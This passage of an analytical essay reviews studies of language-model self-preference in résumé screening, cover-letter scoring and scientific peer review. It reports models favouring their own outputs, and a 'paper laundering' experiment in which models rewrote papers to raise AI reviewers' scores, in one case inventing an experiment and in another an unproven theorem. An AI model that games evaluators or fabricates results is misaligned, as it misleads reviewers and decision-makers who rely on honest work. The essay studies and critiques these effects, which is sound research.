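Preferences between models were weaker and less consistent. After the statistical adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over Llama's by 15.5 points and over GPT-4o's by 12, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own. When the researchers used the human verdicts to control for quality, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's. An applicant would therefore gain much more from using a chatbot at all than from finding out which one the employer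 uses.

To estimate the effect on shortlists, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each round, five candidates each had two versions of their résumé, one with a summary by the evaluator model and one with a human-written summary, and the evaluator picked four of the ten. The versions with the evaluator's own summary were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. Taken literally, the 60% figure means that these versions filled about 2.5 of the four places and the human versions 1.5. But the paper also uses "more likely" for gaps in percentage points, and a 60-point gap in their shares of the places would mean 3.2 against 0.8.

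In either case, the simulation exaggerates how much a summary matters, because the competing candidates are identical except for their summaries. Real applicants also differ in experience and skills, so the wording of the summary decides fewer cases.

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, they instructed the evaluator not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. In the second, they added two small models with little self-preference and took a majority vote.

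| Evaluator | No remedy | New instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The majority vote looks like the clear winner, but two voters tossing coins would also have cut the bias in half. They would both back GPT-4o's summary a quarter of the time, both back the applicant's a quarter of the time, and leave the decision to GPT-4o in the other half. GPT-4o's summary would then win

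0.25 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.705

or 70.5% of the time, which is a gap of 41 points instead of 82. The small models may have contributed more than coins would, but the study measured only the panel's bias and not whether it chose better summaries. An employer would need to know both before adopting this remedy.

### A control group for self-preference

A judge that can't tell a good answer from a bad one will sometimes choose its own bad answer by accident. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies often counted such accidents as self-preference. A model is likely to have trouble judging answers to questions it got wrong itself, so these accidents should be common.

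Their control group works as follows:

1. Find a question that the judge answered wrongly and a second model answered correctly.
2. Show the judge both answers and record how strongly it favours its own wrong one.
3. Find a third model that also answered the question wrongly.
4. Put this model's wrong answer in place of the judge's, and repeat the comparison.
5. Subtract the second result from the first.

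The question is equally hard in both comparisons, but in the second, neither answer is the judge's own. Any preference left after the subtraction is better evidence of self-preference. On open-ended tasks without a right answer, a panel of other models decides which response is worse.

Two results from a general-knowledge test show how much difference this makes. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 35.5% of its vote and other models' wrong answers 35.2%, a gap of only 0.3 points. The larger Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4% and other models' 42.1%, a 23.3-point preference that uncertainty doesn't explain.

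Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to evaluator uncertainty. About half of the individual results stopped being statistically significant. The paper's introduction and conclusion support this reading of the 89.6%, but its abstract applies the figure to a different quantity.

The self-preference results for mathematics mostly disappeared, and so did the early findings on news summaries. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own inferior ones by 18–23 points. Self-preference remained in all six tests of translation and truthfulness, and in most tests of general knowledge. Larger models still tended to show more of it. Asking the judge to reason before choosing had seemed to help in earlier work, but gave inconsistent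 results here.

This seriously challenges the idea that petitioners gain by using the same chatbot as the office, but it is less of a challenge to the claim that models favour model-written text over human writing. The control replaces one model's text with another's, so the subtraction removes any preference the judge has for both texts because a model wrote them. Such a preference could explain Laurito and colleagues' product-description results and most of the résumé results.

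Xu and colleagues' data could help settle this. If GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's summaries over applicants' about as often as it chose its own, then recognising or favouring its own work would explain little of the 82%.

### Scoring against a checklist

An office could try to limit such preferences by asking a model specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether a grant proposal includes a budget. Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this approach in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), using twelve models that both wrote and judged responses. In two of the three tests, a program could check each criterion, such as whether a response contained no commas or whether code gave the right output.

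They measured how often a judge wrongly passed a response that had failed a criterion. They then divided the rate for the judge's own failed responses by the rate for those from unrelated models, which served as a control. A ratio of 1 indicates no self-preference. On the coding test, most judges scored clearly above 1, and GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as other models' faulty code.

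That ratio doesn't measure how common the mistakes were. A model that wrongly passes 40% of its own failures and 2% of other models' failures has a ratio of 20, and so does one that wrongly passes 2% and 0.1%. GPT-5 still got 97% of its coding verdicts right. A strong model may fail only where errors are hard to spot, but this explains only part of the gap. When Pombal and colleagues compared responses that were similarly hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio remained between about 7 and 15.

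On the instruction-following test, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, though most were too close to 1 to be conclusive. In a medical test with subjective criteria, GPT-5 overrated its own output by about 4 points out of 100, after adjustment for its general leniency. The smallest Gemma model overrated its own by nearly 11 points, and the Llama models showed no consistent self-preference. Self-preference was especially likely on criteria about communication.

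Checklists seem to produce much less self-preference than asking which of two texts is better. Asking for a single overall score worked about as well as a checklist. A panel of five models from different companies reduced the bias further but did not remove it. For public comments, though, a checklist can miss something as unusual as the resident's point about Tuesday nights, just as the consultation tools' lists of themes can.

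### Eleven writers and nine evaluators

The fullest test of two-sided use is the cover-letter experiment by Pagan and colleagues. They matched each of ten real job advertisements with 50 real CVs, half a strong fit for the job and half a moderate fit. Each of 11 models wrote a letter for every candidate, which gave 5,500 letters. Nine of those models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, based on the CV alone, the letter alone or both. With four repetitions of each, this came to 414,000 evaluations.

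The main measure is the preference gap, which is how far an evaluator's scores for one writer's letters lie above or below its average for all eleven writers:

Δ(e, w) = average over all jobs j and candidates c of [s(e, j, c, w) − s̄(e, j, c)]

Here s(e, j, c, w) is the score that evaluator e gives candidate c for job j when writer w drafted the letter, and s̄(e, j, c) is the average of e's scores for that candidate and job across all eleven letters. Suppose an evaluator scores one candidate 6.0 on average and 6.5 with the letter by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference for that candidate is +0.5. The preference gap is the average of these differences over all 500 candidates.

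With the letter alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average gap (+0.45), followed by GPT-4o mini (+0.44) and Gemini 3 Flash (+0.36). Two small models that can run on a laptop, DeepSeek-R1-8B (−0.26) and Llama 3.1 8B (−0.53), had the lowest gaps. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the top of the ranking changed. GPT-5 mini rose from −0.12 to +0.12 and tied with Gemini 3.5 Flash, while GPT-4o mini fell to −0.05. The two laptop models stayed at the bottom.

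The next table compares the three conditions. The agreement figures are rank correlations, where 1 means two evaluators ranked everyone in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

| What the evaluator saw | Agreement on candidates | Agreement on writers | Highest average gap | Strong candidates' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV | 0.92 | – | – | 2.25 points |
| Letter | 0.88 | 0.63 | +0.45 | 1.89 points |
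| Letter and CV | 0.91 | 0.27 | +0.12 | 2.12 points |

The evaluators agreed closely about who the best candidates were, whatever they read. A strong candidate's lead over a moderate one was many times larger than the advantage from a good writer model. When the evaluators had the CV, they relied less on the letter and mostly stopped agreeing about which model wrote best. The writer model therefore matters mainly for candidates close to the cut-off.

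Models' preference for their own letters became more prominent when the CV was included, but other models shared much of it. DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters 0.22 points above its average rating on a ten-point scale. The published averages imply that the other eight evaluators also rated those letters about 0.09 points above their averages, which leaves DeepSeek's premium for its own writing at about 0.13. The same calculation gives premiums of 0.08 for GPT-5 mini and 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

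### How many candidates lose their place

Pagan and colleagues tested whether such small gaps could change a shortlist. They had each evaluator rank 50 candidates by CV, then gave the top 25 candidates letters written by one model and the other 25 letters written by another. They counted how many of the original top 25 dropped out of the top half.

Even when everyone used the same writer model, about 8% of the top group, or two people in 25, dropped out of it because the letters added information and the scores varied. The worst pairing, in which stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B and weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, raised that share by another 7.3 percentage points, or 1.8 people in 25. With some individual evaluators, the worst pairings displaced about 3.2 extra people.

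The 1.8 figure is an upper estimate for this group of writers, averaged across evaluators. It assumes that every strong candidate uses the worst-rated model and every weaker one uses a favoured model. In a real pool, both groups would use a mixture. The figure could be too low for people who write their own letters, because the experiment didn't include them. Pagan and colleagues expect them to do even worse, based on earlier studies such as the résumé experiment.

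They also worry that free models that run on laptops will put poorer applicants at a disadvantage. The two laptop models in the experiment were much smaller than most of the others, so their low scores may reflect their size rather than where they run. The link with income is also less certain because many people who can't afford a subscription would use a free online chatbot instead.

### Which cues the evaluators reward

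Pagan and colleagues measured 19 features of each letter and estimated how much each one affected the score when evaluators saw only the letter. Similarity to the job advertisement, measured with embeddings, had the strongest effect, with a weight of 0.83, compared with 0.30 for readability, the next strongest. All nine evaluators gave higher scores to letters that were more similar to the advertisement. They also scored longer letters higher and letters with more paragraphs lower.

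This explains why GPT-4o mini did so well when evaluators saw only the letter, since its letters echoed the advertisement more than any other model's. Its letters benefited mostly from other models' scoring rather than from self-preference, because as an evaluator GPT-4o mini gave similarity to the advertisement less weight than any other model did. When evaluators also saw the CV, similarity to the CV mattered as much as similarity to the advertisement, and GPT-4o mini lost its advantage.

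Evaluators may be partly justified in rewarding letters that echo the advertisement, because a letter for a candidate with relevant experience will naturally resemble the job description. But the writer models also echoed the advertisement to make up for weak CVs. Letters for strong candidates were slightly closer to the CV than to the advertisement, while letters for moderate candidates were closer to the advertisement. This may be one reason the strong candidates' lead was smallest when evaluators saw only the letter.

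The measured features explained almost as much of the variation in scores as knowing which model had written each letter. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to recognise a particular model's writing to favour it. Even without knowing which chatbots applicants used, an employer can check whether a screening system rewards long letters or borrowed phrases.

The employer would have to run this check on the same kinds of documents the system will read. Of the evaluators, Gemini 3.5 Flash's rankings depended most on the writer model when it saw only the letter, but least when it also saw the CV. An employer that tested with letters alone would therefore have rejected the evaluator that was most neutral when CVs were included. DeepSeek V3.2, unlike most of the others, became more sensitive to the writer model when the CV was added.

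### When only the presentation changes

Presentation can also change results without favouring any particular writer. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations and produced five versions of each résumé. One was a plain list of bullet points. The others added repetition, turned the bullets into paragraphs, polished the prose as a chatbot might, or contained errors like those that occur when software extracts text from a document. A program checked that the qualifications stayed the same.

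Six small, freely available models scored every résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of candidates for the same job. Changing the presentation altered 28.5–45.6% of these comparisons, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B identified the stronger candidate most often (78% of the time), yet 29.6% of its comparisons changed.

In these figures, Chen and Xiao counted a change when two candidates swapped places and also when they tied in one version and one of them led in another. In a fifth of the pairs, the candidates were equally qualified, so a tie would be the right answer, and a small change in score could break it. The study doesn't report how often the models would have changed their scores if given the same résumé twice, so some of the instability may be ordinary randomness.

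The test was lenient in one respect, because both candidates in a pair received the same change in presentation. In a real pool, one might send polished paragraphs and the other a badly converted file. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, simulated file-conversion errors changed 47% of comparisons and chatbot-style polish changed 40%. An office that wants fairer results may therefore gain as much from checking how its software reads attachments as from worrying about who used a chatbot.

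Simple keyword-matching programs were far more stable, with changes in only 4–5% of comparisons, but they identified the stronger candidate less than half the time, so their stability was of little use.

### When an official makes the decision

The evaluators in these experiments all returned a score or a choice, but no official used it to decide a case. The effect on a petitioner depends on how the office uses the score. Suppose an agency receives 500 comments, a model ranks them, and an official reads the top 50. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an average comment has a 10% chance of reaching the official. A writer model that adds 0.12 points to a comment's score raises that chance to about 11%, and one that adds 0.45 points raises it to about 16%.

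The larger figure may be the better guide for public comments. In the hiring experiment, the gap shrank because the CV gave evaluators separate evidence about the candidate, and public comments usually come without such evidence. The resident's dated photographs could provide it, but only if the model can read them.

The evaluators rewarded text that echoed the job advertisement, and models that rank comments on a proposed rule might similarly reward text that echoes the rule. The models that Spangher and colleagues tested already wrote mostly about procedure. A ranking model that rewarded this would favour such comments over first-hand reports, though nobody has tested whether agencies' systems do so.

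An official who reads the comments in full might correct the ranking. People in the product experiment mostly chose the human-written descriptions, and the résumé judges sometimes preferred the applicant's version when the model didn't. In real conference reviews, where people make the final decision, there is only weak evidence that model-assisted reviewers favour model-assisted papers. However, Lehr and colleagues cite research in which bias in AI recommendations carried over into people's decisions. Officials also can't correct the ranking of a comment they never see because it falls outside the top 50.

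Measuring this would require real staff. One group could rule on a set of submissions with the model's scores and another group without them, with human-written and model-written versions of each submission divided between the groups. Researchers could see whether the scores changed the rulings, and whether staff who saw the scores still opened the low-ranked submissions.

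## Scientific peer review, where both sides can be observed

Scientific peer review comes closest to providing such evidence from real decisions. The petitioners are authors. Experts called reviewers score each paper and list its strengths and weaknesses. At large machine-learning conferences, a senior researcher called an area chair then reads the reviews and writes a *metareview*, which recommends acceptance or rejection. ICLR, one of these conferences, publishes all of this, even for most rejected papers, so an analyst can estimate how much of each paper, review and metareview a model wrote and compare the estimates with the outcome.

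Sharma and colleagues collected more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. In the latest ICLR they studied, 3.3% of papers, 26.7% of reviews and about 49% of metareviews exceeded their threshold of 15% model-written text. The decision-makers therefore used language models much more than the applicants did, at least for writing. NeurIPS and ICML publish few rejected papers, so most of the evidence about weak papers comes from ICLR.

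Detectors give different estimates of how many reviews involve a language model. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used labels from Pangram, while *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used two other detectors, MELD and GigaCheck.

| Method | ICLR 2025 reviews flagged | ICLR 2026 reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MELD | 17.8% | 44.6% |
| GigaCheck | 15.9% | 16.5% |
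| Pangram, "fully AI-generated" | – | 21% |

Detectors disagree partly because they classify model-edited text differently. When Gusev had a model polish human reviews without changing their points, MELD flagged 39.5% of them and GigaCheck flagged 7.7%. A flagged review may therefore contain a person's own criticisms, reworded by a model.

### Why the apparent favouritism shrinks

Model-assisted reviewers at ICLR seemed to favour model-assisted papers by 0.38 points. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for subject area, since some research areas use models more and also score differently, which could have explained the gap. The adjusted figure was still 0.376 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.53.

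Comparing reviews of the same paper cut the figure to 0.096. Reviewers who used a model scored model-assisted papers 0.340 points higher than other reviewers did, and scored the remaining papers 0.244 points higher. The p-value is 0.058, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 6% of the time if there were no favouritism.

Almost all of the change came from the model-assisted papers, whose extra points fell from 0.629 to 0.340, while those of other papers fell only from 0.253 to 0.244. The first analysis compared different papers, and the model-assisted papers that went to model-assisted reviewers were probably somewhat better than those that went to unaided reviewers. The same-paper comparison also leaves out papers that received only one kind of review, which may have contributed to the change.

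What remains may not be favouritism either. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality, then compared the other reviews. If the review they had set aside gave a score of 3 or less, model-assisted reviewers scored the paper 0.4–0.5 points higher than unaided reviewers did. For better papers the gap was close to zero. About 52% of the model-assisted papers were in the weak group, compared with 28% of the others. If every weak paper gains 0.45 points from a model-assisted reviewer and no other paper gains anything, the difference between the two averages is

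0.52 × 0.45 − 0.28 × 0.45 = 0.11

This is about as large as the remaining 0.096, so reviewers' leniency toward all weak papers, regardless of who or what wrote them, could explain the entire remaining difference. Within groups of papers of similar quality, the differences ranged from −0.09 to +0.37 points, and none was statistically significant. But each group had only 29 to 173 model-assisted papers, too few to rule out a modest bias.

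The average ratings of accepted papers show little sign of favouritism:

| | Review without a model | Review with a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Paper without a model** | 6.47 | 6.41 |
| **Paper with a model** | 6.48 | 6.55 |

Among accepted papers, the interaction is 0.13, and its confidence interval includes zero. These papers are a poor test of the interaction, however, because papers are accepted mostly for their high scores. This selection removes the weak papers, where reviewers differed most, and makes the four cells look alike.

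Unaided reviewers may have their own bias. Among weak papers, they scored model-assisted ones about a point lower than others in the same quality group, but they showed no such gap among strong papers. They may have been penalizing the prose of papers they already disliked. The model-assisted papers may also have been worse in ways that the single review used to measure quality doesn't capture.

### When the model works alone

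Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review a sample of papers from ICLR 2025 by itself, which is a useful comparison because a human reviewer who consults a model can ignore it. GPT-4o's scores were 2.25 points above the human scores for model-assisted papers and 1.62 points above for the others. This difference of 0.63 points is more than six times the corresponding difference in real reviews.

GPT-4o gives nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, which could produce this difference without any favouritism. Suppose it gave every paper 6.5, and people gave model-assisted papers 4.25 on average and the others 4.88. The gaps between its scores and theirs would be 2.25 and 1.62. People rate accepted papers about equally whether or not a model helped write them, and among those papers the difference was only −0.04.

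The smaller effect in real reviews suggests that reviewers weren't just copying scores from a model. They may have lowered the model's scores, asked it for a harsher review, or chosen their own scores first and used the model only to write the review. The published reviews would look the same in each case.

Area chairs also seem to have kept their own judgement. Sharma and colleagues compared papers in the same subject area with similar average scores and similar disagreement among reviewers. Papers with a model-assisted metareview had 1.24 times the odds of acceptance, which would raise an even chance to about 55%. Chairs may use models mostly for acceptances, where metareviews are easier to write because they largely summarise praise, or lenient chairs may be more willing to use models, so the difference doesn't show that models influenced the chairs' decisions.

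On its own, GPT-4o was a much harsher chair than the conference's own chairs. Given the reviews of 230 papers, it accepted 44. The conference had accepted all of those, plus 63 that the model rejected. As a reviewer, the same model had been too generous. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it took the rating scale literally. An 8 is labelled "accept" on the scale, but reviewers generally reserve it for very good papers. An office can't assume that a model that is lenient at one step will be lenient at the next.

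### Do reviewers still find different problems?

A second reviewer is useful mainly for noticing what the first one missed. To see whether AI reviews reduce this benefit, Baumann and colleagues compared reviews of different papers, using all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers at ICLR 2026. The average embedding similarity was 0.486 among the 15,899 reviews that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated, and 0.467 among the rest. The standardized difference (d) was 0.29, which means a random pair of AI-generated reviews is more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time. AI-generated reviews were also longer, and d fell to 0.14 among reviews of similar length. It was 0.35 when the comparison covered only the weaknesses and questions, so the similarity isn't confined to standard opening summaries.

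The effect was much larger in a simulation in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 of the papers. Simulated reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the human reviews (d = 1.47). The 1.47 isn't directly comparable to the 0.29, which is based on reviews of different papers. On that measure, d was 1.41 for Claude and 3.55 for GPT-5.1, still far higher than in the real reviews.

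The simulation used one fixed set of instructions, and its reviews averaged 1,341 words, about three times as long as a typical human review. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in 22% of Claude's reviews, while no phrase appeared in even 1% of a sample of real AI-generated reviews. Real reviewers use different models and ask them for different things, which probably preserves some variety. If a conference or agency ran one system with one set of instructions, its reviews would look more like the simulated ones.

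Embeddings can't show whether two reviews make the same criticism. Gusev therefore had a model, GPT-6 Luna, list the separate problems that each review raised and match those that were the same. The overlap between two reviews is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises eight problems, another raises five and they have one in common, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%.

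At ICLR, the average overlap between reviews rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027, whose reviews appeared in November 2026. A third review raised an average of 5.46 problems that the first two had not, down from 6.12 a year earlier. Authors still get mostly new points from each reviewer.

Some of this rise could come from the review form, which in 2027 began asking for "critical" strengths and weaknesses and may have led reviewers to list the same main faults. The form can't explain differences between reviews of one paper, because every reviewer fills in the same form. In 2026–2027, two reviews that MELD flagged overlapped by 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar wording explains little of this, since having a model polish or rewrite old human reviews raised their overlap by less than one point. Reviewers who use models may also differ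 from those who don't, for example by having less time to read.

Overlap between unflagged reviews rose too, from 10.8% to 14.5%. The new form may have caused this, or some reviewers may have reworded criticisms from a model.

The number of reviewers who use a model makes a big difference. In a study of papers from *Nature* and related journals, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people. An AI reviewer and a person overlapped about as little as two people did. On a panel of three, replacing one person with an AI reviewer would therefore leave the average overlap at around 3.4%. Replacing two would raise it to

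(20.9 + 3.4 + 3.4) / 3 = 9.2%

and replacing all three would raise it to 20.9%. Each reviewer who switches to a model may reasonably think that it does no harm, and the first one is nearly right. MELD flagged 45% of ICLR reviews in 2026 and 63% in 2027. If flagged reviews are spread randomly across papers, the share of pairs in which both are flagged went from 20% to 39%.

### Whose scores predict acceptance

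Baumann and colleagues also asked whether AI scores are as informative as human ones, judging both against the conference's final decisions. They used AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two accepted papers score 7 and 5, and two rejected papers score 6 and 3. The accepted paper has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Scores unrelated to the decision would give 0.5.

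For the 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI-generated review, average scores from the human reviews had an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the AI-generated reviews. Baumann and colleagues present this difference as a practical drawback of monoculture.

The comparison favours the human scores partly because there were more of them per paper. About four-fifths of the reviews were not fully AI-generated, so a typical paper in this group had perhaps three human reviews and one AI review. An average of three scores predicts better than a single score, even if all the reviewers are equally good. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUC was 0.798 for the human scores and 0.751 for the AI scores, a gap less than half as large as before.

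People also made the decision after reading the human reviews, so it is not an independent measure of quality. If area chairs recognised some reviews as AI-generated and discounted them, human scores would predict acceptance better even if the AI reviewers judged papers better. The same problem affects Sharma and colleagues' finding that 77.7% of human scores fell on the same side of the acceptance threshold as the final decision, compared with 73.8% of model-assisted scores.

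A fairer test would need an outcome that the reviewers didn't influence, such as whether other researchers can reproduce the results. Human scores might not predict such an outcome well either. Baumann and colleagues cite a study that found no correlation between review scores and later citations among accepted papers.

### Rewriting a paper for its reviewer

If model reviewers reward a certain style, authors can use a model to write in it. Baumann and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 the 60 papers and their AI reviews, and had them rewrite each paper to earn a higher score. Nobody checked the results before other AI reviewers scored them. This "paper laundering" cost about 25 cents a paper and raised scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10, across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models.

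GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which is consistent with self-preference. Claude's scores rose too, so an author could benefit without knowing which model the reviewer used. The papers also became more alike, with the average similarity between their abstracts and introductions rising from 0.497 to 0.529, or 6.5% (d = 1.02).

Most of the changes were stylistic. On average, the models added 52 hedging words such as "may" to each paper and removed 29, and they added 34 words of emphasis such as "robust" and removed 23. Baumann and colleagues also read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. One now contained an invented experiment with accuracy figures, and another contained a new theorem that the original had no proof for.

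No humans scored the rewritten papers, so some of the 0.45 points may be a fair reward for clearer writing. In a related study, *LLM-REVal* (2025), simulated AI reviewers gave model-written papers higher scores than matched human-written ones, and human judges checked the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. The judges preferred the human-written paper 57% of the time and the model-written one 33% of the time. Because these were the most extreme pairs, they show that AI reviewers can be badly wrong but not how often.

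If one of a paper's four reviews came from an AI system, a gain of 0.45 points in that review would raise the paper's average by only 0.11. If all four did, the average would rise by the full 0.45. The gain from rewriting a paper therefore grows as more reviewers delegate their reviews to AI systems.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

Baumann and colleagues conclude that current AI systems should not produce reviews, and they answer four objections. The most important objection is that human reviewers are also biased and inconsistent. An experiment at NeurIPS in 2021 suggested that different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

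They answer that human reviewers with different training have different blind spots, so their mistakes partly cancel out when a chair combines their reviews. Models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so a second AI review may just repeat the first one's error. This is Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument about a shared ranking, applied to a panel of reviewers.

The argument depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If each reviewer's error has variance σ² and any two reviewers' errors have correlation ρ, the error in the average of n reviews has variance

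σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Suppose human reviewers' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The error in the average of three human reviews then has a standard deviation of √(4/3) = 1.15. Suppose AI reviewers are individually more accurate, with a standard deviation of 1.5, but their errors have a correlation of 0.7. The standard deviation for the average of three AI reviews is then √(2.25 × 2.4 / 3) = 1.34, so the AI panel is less accurate than the human panel. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be √(2.25 × 1.4 / 3) = 1.02, and the AI panel would be more accurate. In this example, the two panels are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.39.

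Nobody can measure these errors directly because there is no agreed true score for a paper. In the sample of 60 papers, GPT-5.1's scores correlated with Claude's at 0.49, while two human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.14. On its own, this gap could mean either that the models share a bias or that their scores reflect quality more accurately than human scores do.

The correlation between AI and human scores helps separate the two explanations. If both kinds of reviewer were judging the same quality and all their errors were independent, the correlation would be about √(0.14 × 0.49) = 0.26. It was actually 0.15, which suggests that the models agree partly on something that people don't see or don't value. But GPT-5.1 alone reached 0.26, and 60 papers are too few for a firm conclusion. Without a true score to compare against, nobody can show whether AI reviewers are more or less biased than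 human ones.

Centralised error also makes a system easier to game. A phrase that impresses one human reviewer may annoy another, but in the rewriting experiment a single low-effort method worked on three different models.

Baumann and colleagues give three replies to the possible objection that rewriting simply makes papers better: only the text changed, authors are responsible for anything a model invents, and even well-written papers would become more uniform. The concern about uniformity applies to everyone, while the one about invention applies mainly to authors who don't check the rewrite.

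They answer the objection that AI will improve by saying that variety and resistance to gaming are minimum requirements, and that a system that met them would still raise questions about who is accountable for its decisions. The rise in overlap at ICLR in 2027 suggests that better models haven't yet solved the problem of variety. They answer the objection that nobody can enforce a ban by saying they aren't asking for one. They want conferences to test AI tools before letting them influence decisions, which seems reasonable whatever one thinks of their other arguments.

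### One journal before and after ChatGPT

Conference records begin when a paper is submitted, and they don't show whether models change who submits or how much. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues could study this in *More Versus Better* (2026) because they edit *Organization Science*, a management journal. They analysed 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026, using Pangram to estimate AI writing in each abstract and review.

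Submissions rose by 42% from the two years around ChatGPT's release to the two years after that. The number with little or no AI writing fell, so papers with more AI writing accounted for all the growth. Many authors who would have submitted anyway must have started using a model, so not every AI-written paper was an extra submission.

The incentive to publish seems to matter. Gartenberg and colleagues identified business schools that had published more in leading journals after a ranking began counting such articles in 2005. After ChatGPT's release, these schools' submissions grew by about 1.2 more papers a year per school than those of similar schools that hadn't responded to the ranking. The extra papers all contained noticeable AI writing.

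Papers with a lot of AI writing did badly:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer significant, so the editors probably weren't rejecting papers because they sounded AI-written. Heavy use of a model seems mostly to indicate weaker papers or less successful authors, which fits the ICLR finding that model-assisted papers were more often weak. AI writing also didn't seem to help teams based outside English-speaking countries get past the first screening, although many presumably used it for that purpose.

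Gartenberg and colleagues also report that writing quality fell by 1.28 standard deviations on their main measure between January 2021 and January 2026. That measure, Flesch Reading Ease, depends only on word and sentence length. AI-written abstracts used longer words and more jargon but less passive voice and less hedging, so it is safer to say that the abstracts became harder to read than that they became worse.

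The extra submissions strain the people who handle them. The journal increased its deputy editors, who do the first screening, from six to eleven, and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Authors whose papers contain no AI writing still compete for these volunteers' time.

### What reviewers pay attention to

At *Organization Science*, AI use also changed what reviewers wrote about. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for each reviewer's usual interests. Compared with reviews containing no AI writing, fully AI-written reviews had a larger share of vocabulary about theory (by 0.25 standard deviations) and a smaller share about data (by 0.28). Heavily AI-written reviews covered a narrower mix of topics than fully human ones.

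An editor elsewhere suspected the opposite shift. Nesseler (2026), in *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, describes choosing two reviewers for their knowledge of theory and receiving reports that focused on statistical methods instead. Both reports had a similar structure and ended by asking for more on ethics, which the paper already covered in a full paragraph. The chief editor answered that the reports counted as genuine unless the reviewers had ticked a box disclosing AI use. Nesseler had no proof that the reviewers had used AI, and stepped down from handling the paper.

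Newer models also often base their criticisms of a paper partly on its appendix. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) had four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, review papers with long appendices. For ICLR 2027 papers, 62% of the weaknesses the models raised drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from ICLR 2021–2024. The older GPT-5 stayed below 30%, so this tendency has grown as models have become better at reading long documents.

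The models reviewed a different set of papers, whose appendices had to be at least 15 pages long instead of 10, but this is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. Most of the models' appendix criticisms also involved the main text, often because a detail in one didn't match the other. Human reviewers looking at an appendix were much more likely than the models to complain that the authors had hidden something important there.

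The habit appears to have spread to the reviews people post. In ICLR reviews, 6% of the weaknesses involved the appendix for 2025, 11% for 2026 and 28% for 2027. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the timing doesn't prove that models caused the rise. They also didn't check whether the criticisms were correct, and criticism of an appendix can be valid. But a long list of small faults could make a paper with a good central idea look weak.

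These findings point in different directions partly because the studies measured different things. Gartenberg and colleagues counted words, mostly in reviews from before the newest models, while Ghosh and colleagues traced each criticism to a place in the paper. In both studies, using a model shifted attention away from where human reviewers would have put it, but where it shifted depended on the field and the model. This makes it hard to predict what an agency's model would pick out of public comments. A model that tends to search long attachments might even help a resident whose evidence is in one.

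### Do the reviews change decisions?

Lenient reviews matter most to papers near the borderline. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that Russo and colleagues found AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 gave higher scores, and that borderline papers which received one were more likely to be accepted. Baumann and colleagues' figures for ICLR 2026 also suggest that area chairs take these reviews into account. Adding the AI scores to the human ones raised the AUC from 0.822 to 0.884, which is consistent with chairs looking at the average of all the scores.

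Chairs did overrule some of the lenient model-assisted scores. Sharma and colleagues looked at papers that a human reviewer had given a 5, just below the acceptance threshold. In 92% of the cases where a model-assisted score for one of these papers disagreed with the final decision, the score favoured acceptance and the conference rejected the paper.

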